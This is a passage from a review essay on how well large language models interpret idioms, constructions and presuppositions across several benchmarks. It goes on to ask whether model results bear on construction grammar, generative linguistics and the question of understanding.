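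Mi and colleagues built a dataset called DICE to remove this cue. Each idiom has the same wording in its literal and figurative sentences. For "against the grain", the literal sentence is about carpenters and sanding, and the figurative one is the example in the table above. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, and four people with training in linguistics checked them. The figurative sentences came from MAGPIE and a similar collection. DICE has 2,066 sentences for 402 idioms, and half of the sentences are literal.

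The strictest score counts an idiom as correct only if the model labels all its sentences correctly:

| Model | Sentences right (%) | Idioms with all figurative sentences right (%) | Idioms with all literal sentences right (%) | Idioms with all sentences right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "figurative" | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 93 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 83 | 44 | 33 |
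| GPT-4o | 84 | 69 | 71 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88 | 79 | 80 | 60 |

The first row shows why it helps to change only the context. A model that has memorised only the meaning of "against the grain" has no basis for giving different answers for the carpenters and the woman who caved in. It gets half the sentences right but no idiom right in both contexts. Llama 2 came close to this, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did about equally well on both senses.

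Mi and colleagues take the drop from the first column to the last as evidence that models do not use context effectively. This seems too harsh on the best models. Each idiom has about five sentences on average, so a model that labelled 88 per cent of sentences correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would get every sentence right for about 53 per cent of idioms (0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53). Llama 3.1 got 60 per cent. GPT-4o got 49 per cent, compared with 42 per cent by the same calculation.

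Sentence length is a different cue that could raise scores on DICE. The literal sentences, which GPT-4 wrote, average 15 words, while the figurative ones, which come from real texts, average 28. A program that called every short sentence literal would probably do much better than chance. Mi and colleagues also report no score for people on the finished test. The experts' almost perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.95) was about which of GPT-4's sentences to keep.

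Mi and colleagues found that most models did not do better overall on more common idioms, as usage-based linguists would expect them to. Models tended to do better on the literal uses of common idioms than on those of rarer idioms, but worse on the figurative uses. The study's frequency counts combine the two senses, so some of the "common idioms" may just be strings that people often use literally.

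#### When the answer key is wrong

Phelps and colleagues tested whether models do better on these datasets if they reason step by step before answering. Reasoning raised the larger models' scores by only 0.02 to 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On DICE, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.87 with or without reasoning.

Three of the researchers then read a sample of the answers counted as errors. For models with at least 14 billion parameters, they judged between a third and 60 per cent of these answers defensible, because the label was wrong or the sentence was ambiguous. For the 32-billion-parameter model on DICE, they judged 7 of 15 defensible. If that proportion held for all its errors, its score would be about 0.93 instead of 0.87. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that small differences between strong models on these tests mean little.

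The larger models could usually define the idiom even when they chose the wrong sense, while the smaller ones often could not. So the researchers gave the smaller models definitions written by the 32-billion-parameter model. On a test of whether a paraphrase of an idiom was right, this raised the smallest model's score from 0.58 to 0.66. The definitions made no difference on DICE, where the smallest model still scored at chance, so knowing what an idiom means is evidently not enough to tell whether somebody is using the phrase idiomatically.

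### Eighteen languages

In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. Their dataset, MIDI, has 2,278 idioms from 18 languages and dialects, including Japanese, Kazakh, Yoruba and four kinds of Arabic. Native speakers wrote sentences that use each idiom figuratively and, where possible, literally. They also revised short conversations drafted by GPT-5, and for three of the languages they had to rewrite nearly all of its text.

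The model reads an idiom in context and chooses among four meanings: the correct figurative one, the correct literal one and an incorrect version of each. Guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 75 per cent overall. But in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, which have plenty of training text, Gemini got 99 per cent of the figurative uses right and only 40 per cent of the literal ones. GPT-5.2 got 97 per cent of the figurative uses and 35 per cent of the literal ones right.

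Gemini and GPT-5.2 knew most of the idioms. When asked for an idiom's figurative meaning without context, they chose correctly 95 and 89 per cent of the time, respectively. Almheiri and colleagues also asked what each phrase meant without context, offering only its correct literal and figurative meanings. Gemini strongly preferred the figurative one. Mixtral, an older open model, had almost no preference and did best of all the models on literal uses, at 64 per cent, although it recalled far fewer of the idioms. The preference for the figurative meaning therefore seems to explain much of the models' difficulty with literal uses.

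The Vietnamese part of MIDI shows what a test without literal uses would miss. None of its idioms has a literal version, and both native speakers and the best models scored 100 per cent on a sample of the items.

Almheiri and colleagues gave native speakers of nine languages a tenth of the idioms. The speakers scored 94 per cent on average, compared with 81 for the best commercial model in each language and 72 for the best open one. Their high scores make it unlikely that the wording of the question ("What does the phrase ... mean?") explains the models' errors, though one could read the question as a request for the dictionary meaning.

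The exact size of the gap is still open to doubt. Annotators wrote the answer options to fit the conversations and then reused them for the sentences, so the "correct" literal option sometimes doesn't match the sentence, especially in Japanese. Japanese speakers also had the lowest human score, 88 per cent. Nobody reported human scores for Chinese, which supplies nearly half the idioms in the group where models did worst on literal uses.

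### Choosing a picture

In a multiple-choice test, a model can sometimes find the answer by comparing words, so some researchers have replaced the written options with pictures. In *SemEval-2025 Task 1* (Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2025), a system read a sentence containing an expression such as "bad apple" and ranked five pictures by how well they fitted. For "bad apple", two pictures of children illustrated the idiomatic sense, and the others showed a rotting apple, a sack of apples and half a peach.

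The designers made sure that systems could not use hyphens to tell the senses apart in the Portuguese sentences. Writers of Portuguese normally hyphenate "ovelha-negra" when they mean the black sheep of a family but not when they mean an actual sheep.

The best English system chose the right picture first for 93 per cent of items in a test of only 15, and Pickard and colleagues describe the most effective methods as reaching human level. A larger set used all 100 expressions, each in the sense that the main data had left out. "Elbow grease", for example, was idiomatic in the training data and literal here. The English system scored 83 per cent on this set, and the winning Portuguese system fell from 100 per cent on 13 items to 45 per cent on the larger set. Chance must have played a part with so few items, but a system that had learned to associate an expression with one picture would also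 show this kind of drop.

*MWE-2026 Shared Task* (Arslan, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 15 languages and provided training data only for English and Brazilian Portuguese. The best system, which combined GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the correct picture first 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. With only written captions, it scored 56 per cent, so the pictures added little. The leaderboard has no human score for comparison.

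Most systems did better on literal sentences than on idiomatic ones, the opposite of what happened in MIDI. The picture-matching models that many teams used may explain this. Torunoğlu-Selamet, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding*, gave one such model each expression without a sentence. In English it ranked the literal picture first 90 per cent of the time and the idiomatic one 6 per cent. Neither answer is wrong without a context, but the result shows that the model starts from the literal meaning. One team in the competition worked around this by replacing each idiom with a plain synonym before searching for a picture.

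Testing both the idiomatic and literal senses of "green fingers" catches text models that default to the gardening sense when the phrase is meant literally, and picture models that look for green-coloured fingers when it is meant idiomatically.

A multilingual test also has to allow for idioms that don't translate. Torunoğlu-Selamet and colleagues found that the Ukrainian equivalent of the English "bad apple" is "lousy sheep." The equivalent of "chocolate teapot" is "a basin without a bottom" in Brazil and "a plaster on a wooden leg" in Portugal, while Georgian speakers simply say "an absolutely useless thing."

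### Saying it without the idiom

A test can require a model to write its own paraphrase of an idiom, so that it can't pick the answer from a list. In *Edition 2.0 of the PARSEME Shared Task*, Scholivet, Savary and colleagues (2026) collected 1,742 sentences in 14 languages, each with one idiom, and asked systems to rewrite them without it. At least one of the idiom's words had to disappear, so the French "peine de mort" (death penalty) could not become a longer phrase that contained both "peine" and "mort".

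Native or near-native speakers scored the results in four languages. They gave each paraphrase up to 3 points for the idiom's meaning (*a*), for the rest of the meaning (*b*) and for natural grammar (*c*), and counted the idiom twice:

score = 100 × (2*a* + *b* + *c*) / 12.

A paraphrase that gets the idiom exactly right and keeps the rest but reads awkwardly (3, 3 and 1) scores 83. One that gets the idiom completely wrong but is otherwise perfect (0, 3 and 3) scores 50, which is high for a test of idioms.

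An automatic score based on similarity to human-written paraphrases correlated closely with the human scores (0.92). However, a system can score well on it by changing the text very little. One French system had a high automatic score but came only third in human judgments. A simple baseline with an open OpenAI model averaged 72 out of 100 on the automatic score and was the only entry to cover all 14 languages. Systems specialised for French and Romanian did much better in those languages.

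Scholivet and colleagues also had to keep models from memorising the test. They had previously published their annotated texts online, where AI companies collect training data. OpenAI's crawler sent almost 3 million requests to two of their servers between April and December 2025. For this edition, the team annotated new texts and made its working files private.

Other tests show that scores on one idiom task do not carry over to another. *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?* (September 2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was best at paraphrasing idioms, Kimi K2 at finding them in sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at choosing their meanings. Phi-4-mini is a small model, so its result might reflect how the researchers scored paraphrases more than its knowledge of Bangla.

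*When Words Don't Mean What They Say* (2026), also on Bangla, asks models to explain idioms in their own words but presents each idiom without a surrounding sentence, so a model could succeed by recalling a dictionary entry. *IdiomX* (2026) adds the reverse task of finding the idiom that fits a given context.

### Chocolate crocodiles and artificial intelligence

Tests can also rule out memorised meanings by using phrases that hardly anyone has written before. *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (Coil and Shwartz, 2023) tested how well GPT-3 could explain noun compounds, nouns made of two or more nouns. GPT-3 explained familiar compounds such as "chocolate bunny" almost perfectly but did less well on new ones such as "chocolate crocodile".

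Mi and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the model relies on stored knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but Coil and Shwartz also gave the task to people, and GPT-3 did better than the people on the new compounds. A drop in a model's score is weak evidence of a difference between the model and people if people find the same items hard too. Mi and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Siyan Li and others in which GPT-3's interpretations of new compounds closely matched people's, although it did worse on nonsense strings.

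In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024), Hayley Ross, Kathryn Davidson and Najoung Kim tested whether language models interpret adjective-noun combinations as people do. A red car is a car, but people are less sure whether a counterfeit watch is a watch, and the answer can depend on the noun as well as the adjective. When the context settled the question, the largest models drew the same conclusions as people, including for combinations the models were unlikely to have seen.

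Without a context, people gave different answers to the same question. If 60 per cent of people say a counterfeit watch is a watch, a test with a single right answer would mark "no" as an error, although 40 per cent of people agree with it. Ross and colleagues compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's and found a match on at most 75 per cent of the items. The models were often humanlike by this measure, but a test that counted only the majority answer could not have shown where their spread of answers differed from people's.

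In 2025 the same three researchers tested whether people and models could reach these conclusions by analogy with familiar phrases. Analogy predicted the answers for a large proportion of the combinations, but for some new ones people and models agreed on an answer it did not predict. The researchers concluded that people and models probably also combine the meanings of the words. This is some evidence against the view that similarity to remembered phrases is enough, but not against constructionist theories in general, which also allow for patterns with open slots.

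### What a sentence takes for granted

"Nadia has stopped taking the bus" presupposes that she used to take it, and so does "If Nadia has stopped taking the bus, she'll need a parking space". But the second sentence no longer implies this if the speaker has just said, "I have no idea how Nadia used to get to work." A model that has only learned what "stopped" usually implies will get this last case wrong.

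Weissweiler and colleagues praise NOPE, a presupposition test that Alicia Parrish and colleagues built around such cases in 2021. Parrish and colleagues chose ten constructions that carry presuppositions and collected at least 100 natural examples of each, along with the two sentences before each example. The people who judged the examples could use their knowledge of the world.

Parrish and colleagues found moderate variation in how strongly people drew the inference from most of the ten constructions. The models of the time were right in simple cases but missed the minority in which the context changed people's judgments. Today's models are far stronger, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. Anyone who reuses the test still needs to score the exceptions separately, because a model that always accepted the presupposition would fail on them but do well on average.

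## What the results show about language and about understanding

When a language model handles "let alone" correctly, people may conclude that constructionists are right about language, since a network with no built-in grammar learned the phrase from examples of its use. Or they may conclude that the model understands the phrase. These conclusions need separate evidence, because a model could understand English well even if it works nothing like a human brain, and a small network that imitates a child's learning could understand very little.

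### Learning grammar without built-in rules

Piantadosi makes the boldest case that language models bear on linguistics, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. A language model starts with no rules of grammar, learns by predicting text, and ends up writing fluent stories and limericks. Two features of its design match constructionist theory. It represents each word as a position in a single space that reflects both what the word means and how it combines with others, so it has no separate components for grammar and meaning. Its billions of parameters let it memorise odd constructions alongside general patterns. Weissweiler, He and colleagues argued in 2023 that construction grammar is a good way to study these models, and Goldberg discussed constructionist theory and language models together in a 2024 article, *Usage-based constructionist approaches and large language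 models*.

The main target is Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Any set of sentences fits many possible grammars, yet children settle on the right one, so generative linguists concluded that children are born with strict limits on the grammars they consider. Learning theorists similarly expected a very flexible machine learner to memorise its examples and fail on new ones. As Futrell and Mahowald explain, large networks overturned this expectation. They are flexible enough to memorise all their training data, yet adding parameters beyond that point often improves their performance on new data. Training seems to favour simple solutions without ruling out complicated ones. Children may still be born with strict limits on grammar, but learning a language does not logically require them.

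*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed 25 commentaries with Futrell and Mahowald's article. In one, the child language researcher Ben Ambridge calls language models the existence proof that sceptics used to ask for, a system that learns grammar without rules or categories. He thinks it doesn't matter that models need implausible amounts of text. That is fair if the question is whether any amount of text is enough, but Chomsky's argument was about what a child hears. Ethan Wilcox and Elissa Newport compare 30 trillion words for large models with roughly 100 million for a person, and report that models trained on human-sized data still fall short of people.

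Nobody has shown that inborn grammar would close this gap, either. Researchers have built grammatical structure into networks in several ways, but according to Futrell and Mahowald, this makes learning only somewhat more efficient and leaves the networks far behind children. All of this concerns how people learn grammar. Goldberg conceded in 2013 that one can believe in constructions without believing that general learning abilities are enough to learn them, so showing that grammar can be learned with those abilities does not show that it consists of constructions.

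### Languages that nobody speaks

If a network could learn anything, its success with English would show linguists little. Critics compare networks to epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to model the planets' motion. With enough circles, an astronomer can trace almost any path, so a good fit is no evidence of why planets move as they do.

One way to answer this is to check whether networks learn human languages more easily than unnatural ones. In 2024, Julie Kallini, Futrell, Mahowald and colleagues altered English text by fixed rules. One rule shuffled the words in a complicated but predictable way, and another put a verb's agreement marker exactly four tokens away from the verb. Networks with GPT-2's design learned ordinary English faster than any altered version. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell object in their commentary that the hardest version was a random shuffle,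 with nothing to learn, and that the networks learned several others almost as easily as English. Both descriptions can be true, because the networks could learn English fastest every time but sometimes only by a small margin.

It is also unclear how well people would do. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, German speakers learned an unnatural variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Futrell and Mahowald cite this result in their reply to the commentaries. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues, who consider language models useless for linguistics, cite the same experiment because a brain network that includes Broca's area responded differently to the unnatural rules.

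This dispute matters less to constructionists than to generative linguists, since constructionists do not need to assume that learners are unable to learn strange languages. They can explain the absence of such languages by how people use language. Jennifer Culbertson, Simon Kirby and Kenny Smith describe experiments in which people learn a miniature language and pass it on to the next learner. If nobody has to communicate with the language, it becomes easy to learn but useless. If people have to communicate as well as learn, it develops the kind of structure that real languages have. A network trained only to predict text would therefore lack one source of that structure, the need to communicate, even if it learned exactly as children do.

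### Constructions or rules inside the network

Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with distance, *r*, or with the square of distance. She can write one equation that covers both possibilities,

F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²,

and choose the α that best fits her measurements. A value near 1 favours the first theory, and a value near 0 favours the second. Piantadosi regards training a language model as the same procedure on a huge scale. The parameters cover a vast range of possible theories of language, and training finds one that predicts text well. He adds that if the physicist had written the equation in a more obscure form, she might have the right value of α and still not know which theory it stood for. Linguists are in roughly that position with a trained network.

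This is a good reason to study trained networks, but it weakens the case for treating their success as evidence for constructions. If the possible theories include grammars made of rules, a network's fluency does not show which kind of grammar it has learned. Some results look like rules. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained networks on English-like text in which the subject always stood next to its verb, yet the networks preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are". Other results look more gradient. Papadimitriou and colleagues (2021) found that BERT represents being a subject as a matter of degree, with the subject of a passive sentence less subject-like than that of an ordinary active one. Croft's view of categories would predict this, but a strict rule would not.

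Futrell and Mahowald accept that networks may have learned the structures that generative linguists propose, and say that proof of this would be a striking victory for generative linguistics. They still think the success of models favours the view that people learn language from patterns of word use. A researcher who held that view in the 1980s could look at a modern model and say "I knew it could work", but a generative linguist of the time could not, because engineers did not build models from generative theories.

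This argument supports statistical learning more than construction grammar in particular. Constructionists also say that people learn form and meaning together and avoid "explain me this" through statistical preemption. The evidence that models do either is weak. They pass tests of form long before tests of meaning, and one controlled experiment found no preemption for individual verbs. Models may learn differently from people, so these failures need not count against constructionism. But a theorist who makes that argument can't then use the models' successes as evidence about people.

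### Models as stand-ins for a theory

Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, reject the idea that a model is itself a theory of human language. Their reasons are these:

- People can accept a sentence with clauses nested inside one another once they have more time, which is one reason linguists separate competence from performance. The researchers see no reason to expect extra time to help a model.
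- People know that some correct sentences are unlikely and some incorrect ones are likely. A model gives likelihoods, and it is unclear whether it represents correctness separately.
- Children turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into "Can the boy who is singing dance?" and don't seem to consider moving the first auxiliary verb, which would give "Is the boy who singing can dance?" Some networks trained on speech to children fail to learn the right pattern.

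The first two objections have since weakened. Models that reason before answering do get something like extra time, so a tester could check whether that time helps with nested clauses. The probes that Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained suggest that models contain some information about correctness. The third objection still applies to models trained on about as much text as a child encounters.

A model could still stand in for a theory that is hard to test directly. Ziv and colleagues illustrate this with an invented theory in which learners know that sentences have nested parts but have no other inborn preferences. The learner chooses the grammar G that minimises

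length of G + length of the sentences when described using G,

so a grammar has to be compact and also fit the sentences closely. It is very hard to work out what such a learner would acquire from a child's input. A researcher can instead train a network on a similar amount of text, test it on minimal pairs and treat its success as some evidence that the theory's learner would succeed too. Ziv and colleagues count any preference for the grammatical sentence, however slight, as success. Even so, they conclude that current models give no reason to think that a theory without strong linguistic biases could explain how children learn.

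They also complain that researchers who draw conclusions from models rarely say which theory the models are supposed to support. This is a fair criticism of much constructionist work. But their own illustration is limited because it is a rule-based grammar with compositional meanings, and a network's failure to support that grammar would not refute a theory of stored constructions.

### The middle position

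Futrell and Mahowald seek a middle position between the view that language models make linguistic theory unnecessary and the view that they are irrelevant to it. They compare language models to the artificial vision networks that helped neuroscientists understand the brain. A network trained to recognise objects develops edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, probably because a hard problem has few good solutions. Language is also a hard problem, so brains and networks may solve parts of it in similar ways.

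On this view, linguists still need terms like "subject" even if nothing in a network corresponds to them exactly. Futrell and Mahowald borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which aliens who could predict the movement of every atom in a person's body would still miss something if they did not know that the person wanted coffee and was walking to a café to get it. The term "subject" is useful in the same way because it names a simple pattern that predicts a great deal of messy behaviour.

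Several commentators deny that this is a middle position. Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz call its centrism an illusion because they think it would sacrifice linguistic theory. Philip Resnik imagines aliens who learn to write by reading every text people have produced, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks, which hunt by sensing electricity instead of by echoes. Their answer seems right, but it supports comparing models with people more than it supports treating models as evidence about people.

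Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues raise the most concrete problem. They tested a common Icelandic pattern of gender agreement inside noun phrases. Native speakers accept correct examples 99 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 0.3 per cent of the time. The best model of 2024 was right 57 per cent of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Icelandic children seem to master the pattern after hearing no more than 20 million words, while the largest Icelandic text collection online has about 2.6 billion. The researchers had models rate sentences, which can underestimate what some models have learned, so comparing probabilities would be a useful check. Still, the result makes it harder to generalise from English. Futrell and Mahowald agree that other languages should be a priority, but argue that it would be very surprising if networks could learn English but not Icelandic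 even in principle.

### Whether passing the tests is understanding

A model that draws the right conclusion from "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" has done what a reader does. One view is that understanding consists of this kind of behaviour, if it holds up across enough different tests. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested asking a machine for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and Piantadosi points out that models can now do much more. Futrell and Mahowald find it hard to maintain that the best models do not understand language at all, even if they understand it differently from people.

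On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and varied tests are essential because a new kind of test can always lower the estimate. GPT-4o, for example, did well on ordinary constructional inference but much worse on look-alikes such as "I bought the apples fresh", so its understanding was less reliable than its high score on the ordinary cases suggested.

Luca Capone and Alessandro Lenci hold the opposing view. They argue that linguistics is about how people map forms to meanings, while a model learns from forms and picks up meaning only as far as patterns of words reveal it. If they are right, a text-only model cannot fully learn a construction in Goldberg's sense, a pairing of form and meaning, however well it scores on tests. Piantadosi thinks text may reveal a good deal of meaning. Mathematicians have proved that one can sometimes reconstruct the whole behaviour of a changing system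 from a record of a single measurement over time, and he regards text as a similar partial record of human thought.

Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues raise an objection from usage-based linguistics, whose proponents say that children learn by working out what other people intend. A text collection contains the language this process produces, but not the people. In one study of Finnish and Polish, children heard verb forms for "you" very often, yet they produced the forms for "I" earlier and more accurately, presumably because they wanted to talk about themselves. A computational model of the same learning followed the frequencies and learned the "you" forms first. That model was much simpler than today's, but the result shows why "use" involves more than how often words occur.

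Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke, who work on artificial systems that learn language through interaction, contrast human and machine language learning in the title of their 2024 article, *Humans learn language from situated communicative interactions. What about machines?* "Situated" means the speakers share an environment in which their words have a purpose, as when a child hears "let alone" while looking at two suitcases.

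This is a strong account of how children learn meaning, but it doesn't show that a system that learned another way lacks that meaning. A person can learn "let alone" from a novel, but they already know about weight and effort from experience, so the better question is whether a text-only learner can do without such experience. Attempts to train small models for communicative success have so far given little support to the situated view. Bunzeck and colleagues report that most of these attempts lowered scores on language benchmarks, though they add that the benchmarks test sentences in isolation and so may miss any gains. Futrell and Mahowald expect the dispute to change as models receive images and act as agents with tasks to complete, which gives them something closer to a goal and a setting.

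Existing tests cover only part of what Fillmore and colleagues described. They check whether a model draws the right conclusion from a "let alone" sentence, but not whether it would answer a question with one unprompted, as the parent who had barely got up in time for lunch did. Testing that would require a conversation.

### Writing constructions down

Beuls and Van Eecke also work on an alternative to neural models, in which a computer stores constructions in a form people can read. Their software, Fluid Construction Grammar, applies these constructions to a sentence one after another until it has identified who did what to whom. Earlier grammars of this kind that were learned from examples or conversations covered very little of a language. Van Eecke and Beuls (2026) scaled up the approach in *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated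 Corpora*.

Their program reads sentences in which people have marked the events and participants, and a parser has marked the phrases. From "Old Li Jingtang still tells visitors old war stories" it builds three linked constructions:

1. One recognises "tell" as a verb that may describe some event, without deciding which. ("Tell" can also mean "distinguish".)
2. One recognises a noun phrase, a verb and two more noun phrases, and labels them as the one who acts, the recipient and the thing conveyed. It does not mention "tell", so other verbs can use it later.
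3. One adds the meaning "pass along information" when the other two occur together.

With these constructions the program can analyse a sentence it has never seen, "First, Moses told the people every command in the law". Moses is the speaker, the people are the hearers, and the commands are what he told them.

From 154,391 sentences, the program learned 40,688 constructions, of which 22,568 are sentence patterns. Goldberg's 1995 book has only a handful of patterns, but the program counts each different arrangement of phrases separately. Almost half of all the constructions occurred only once. On 1,000 new sentences, the grammar reached an F1 score of 76.25 out of 100, which combines precision (the share of its labels that are right) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds).

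A tester can look up what the grammar has learned and how often it encountered each combination. In the two-object pattern, "give" occurred 650 times, "tell" 128 times, "show" 62 times and "win" once, while "explain" is not listed. A tester who wants to know how a learner treats an unattested combination can therefore be sure that the chosen combination is unattested. With a neural model, the tester has to search its training text or train a new model to be sure. The tester can also trace a wrong answer to a particular construction, a missing link or a parser mistake, whereas researchers have to infer the cause of a neural model's error from further experiments.

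The grammar can't replace a neural model in most of the tests. It labels participants but does not draw conclusions, so it can't answer whether Emma is harder to help. It also misses the meanings that matter most to constructionists. The annotators tied every event to a word, so the training data didn't record that "The teacher shouted the children into a queue" involves movement, and the grammar did not learn it. Van Eecke and Beuls hope to add such meanings with a newer annotation scheme.

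They suggest that "tell" may get its sense of transfer from the two-object pattern, because "tell" in the sense of "distinguish" never occurs in that pattern. Müller and Wechsler could explain the same counts with two dictionary entries for "tell", so a readable grammar does not settle whether the sense of transfer comes from the pattern or the verb. Such a grammar does meet the demand by Ziv and colleagues for an explicit theory, since anyone can inspect its constructions and find sentences on which they fail.

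### What would count against each position

| Position | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The success of models supports construction grammar | Experiments inside networks find the same rule at work for every verb, however rare and whatever its meaning |
| Children need inborn grammar | A network without built-in grammar learns to form questions from the amount of language a child hears |
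| Models are irrelevant to linguistics | Predictions drawn from models repeatedly turn out to be right about people |
| Models are useful partial guides to human language | Models keep failing on common patterns in languages like Icelandic, despite ample text and better tests |
| Understanding consists of varied, successful behaviour | A program that only looks up stored answers passes the same range of tests |
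| Understanding needs situated communication | A model that learned only from text acts correctly on new sentences as soon as someone connects it to a camera and a robot |
| Explicit grammars are a practical alternative | More annotated text stops improving them while neural models handle the patterns they miss |

Researchers could test on children the hypothesis about new verbs that Misra and Kim drew from their models. The question about stored answers is harder to settle by experiment, because a program would need an impossibly large store of answers to pass tests with new words and new contexts. People who think understanding is a matter of behaviour can cite this in support of their view. Their opponents can reply that how a system works internally would still matter if such a program existed.
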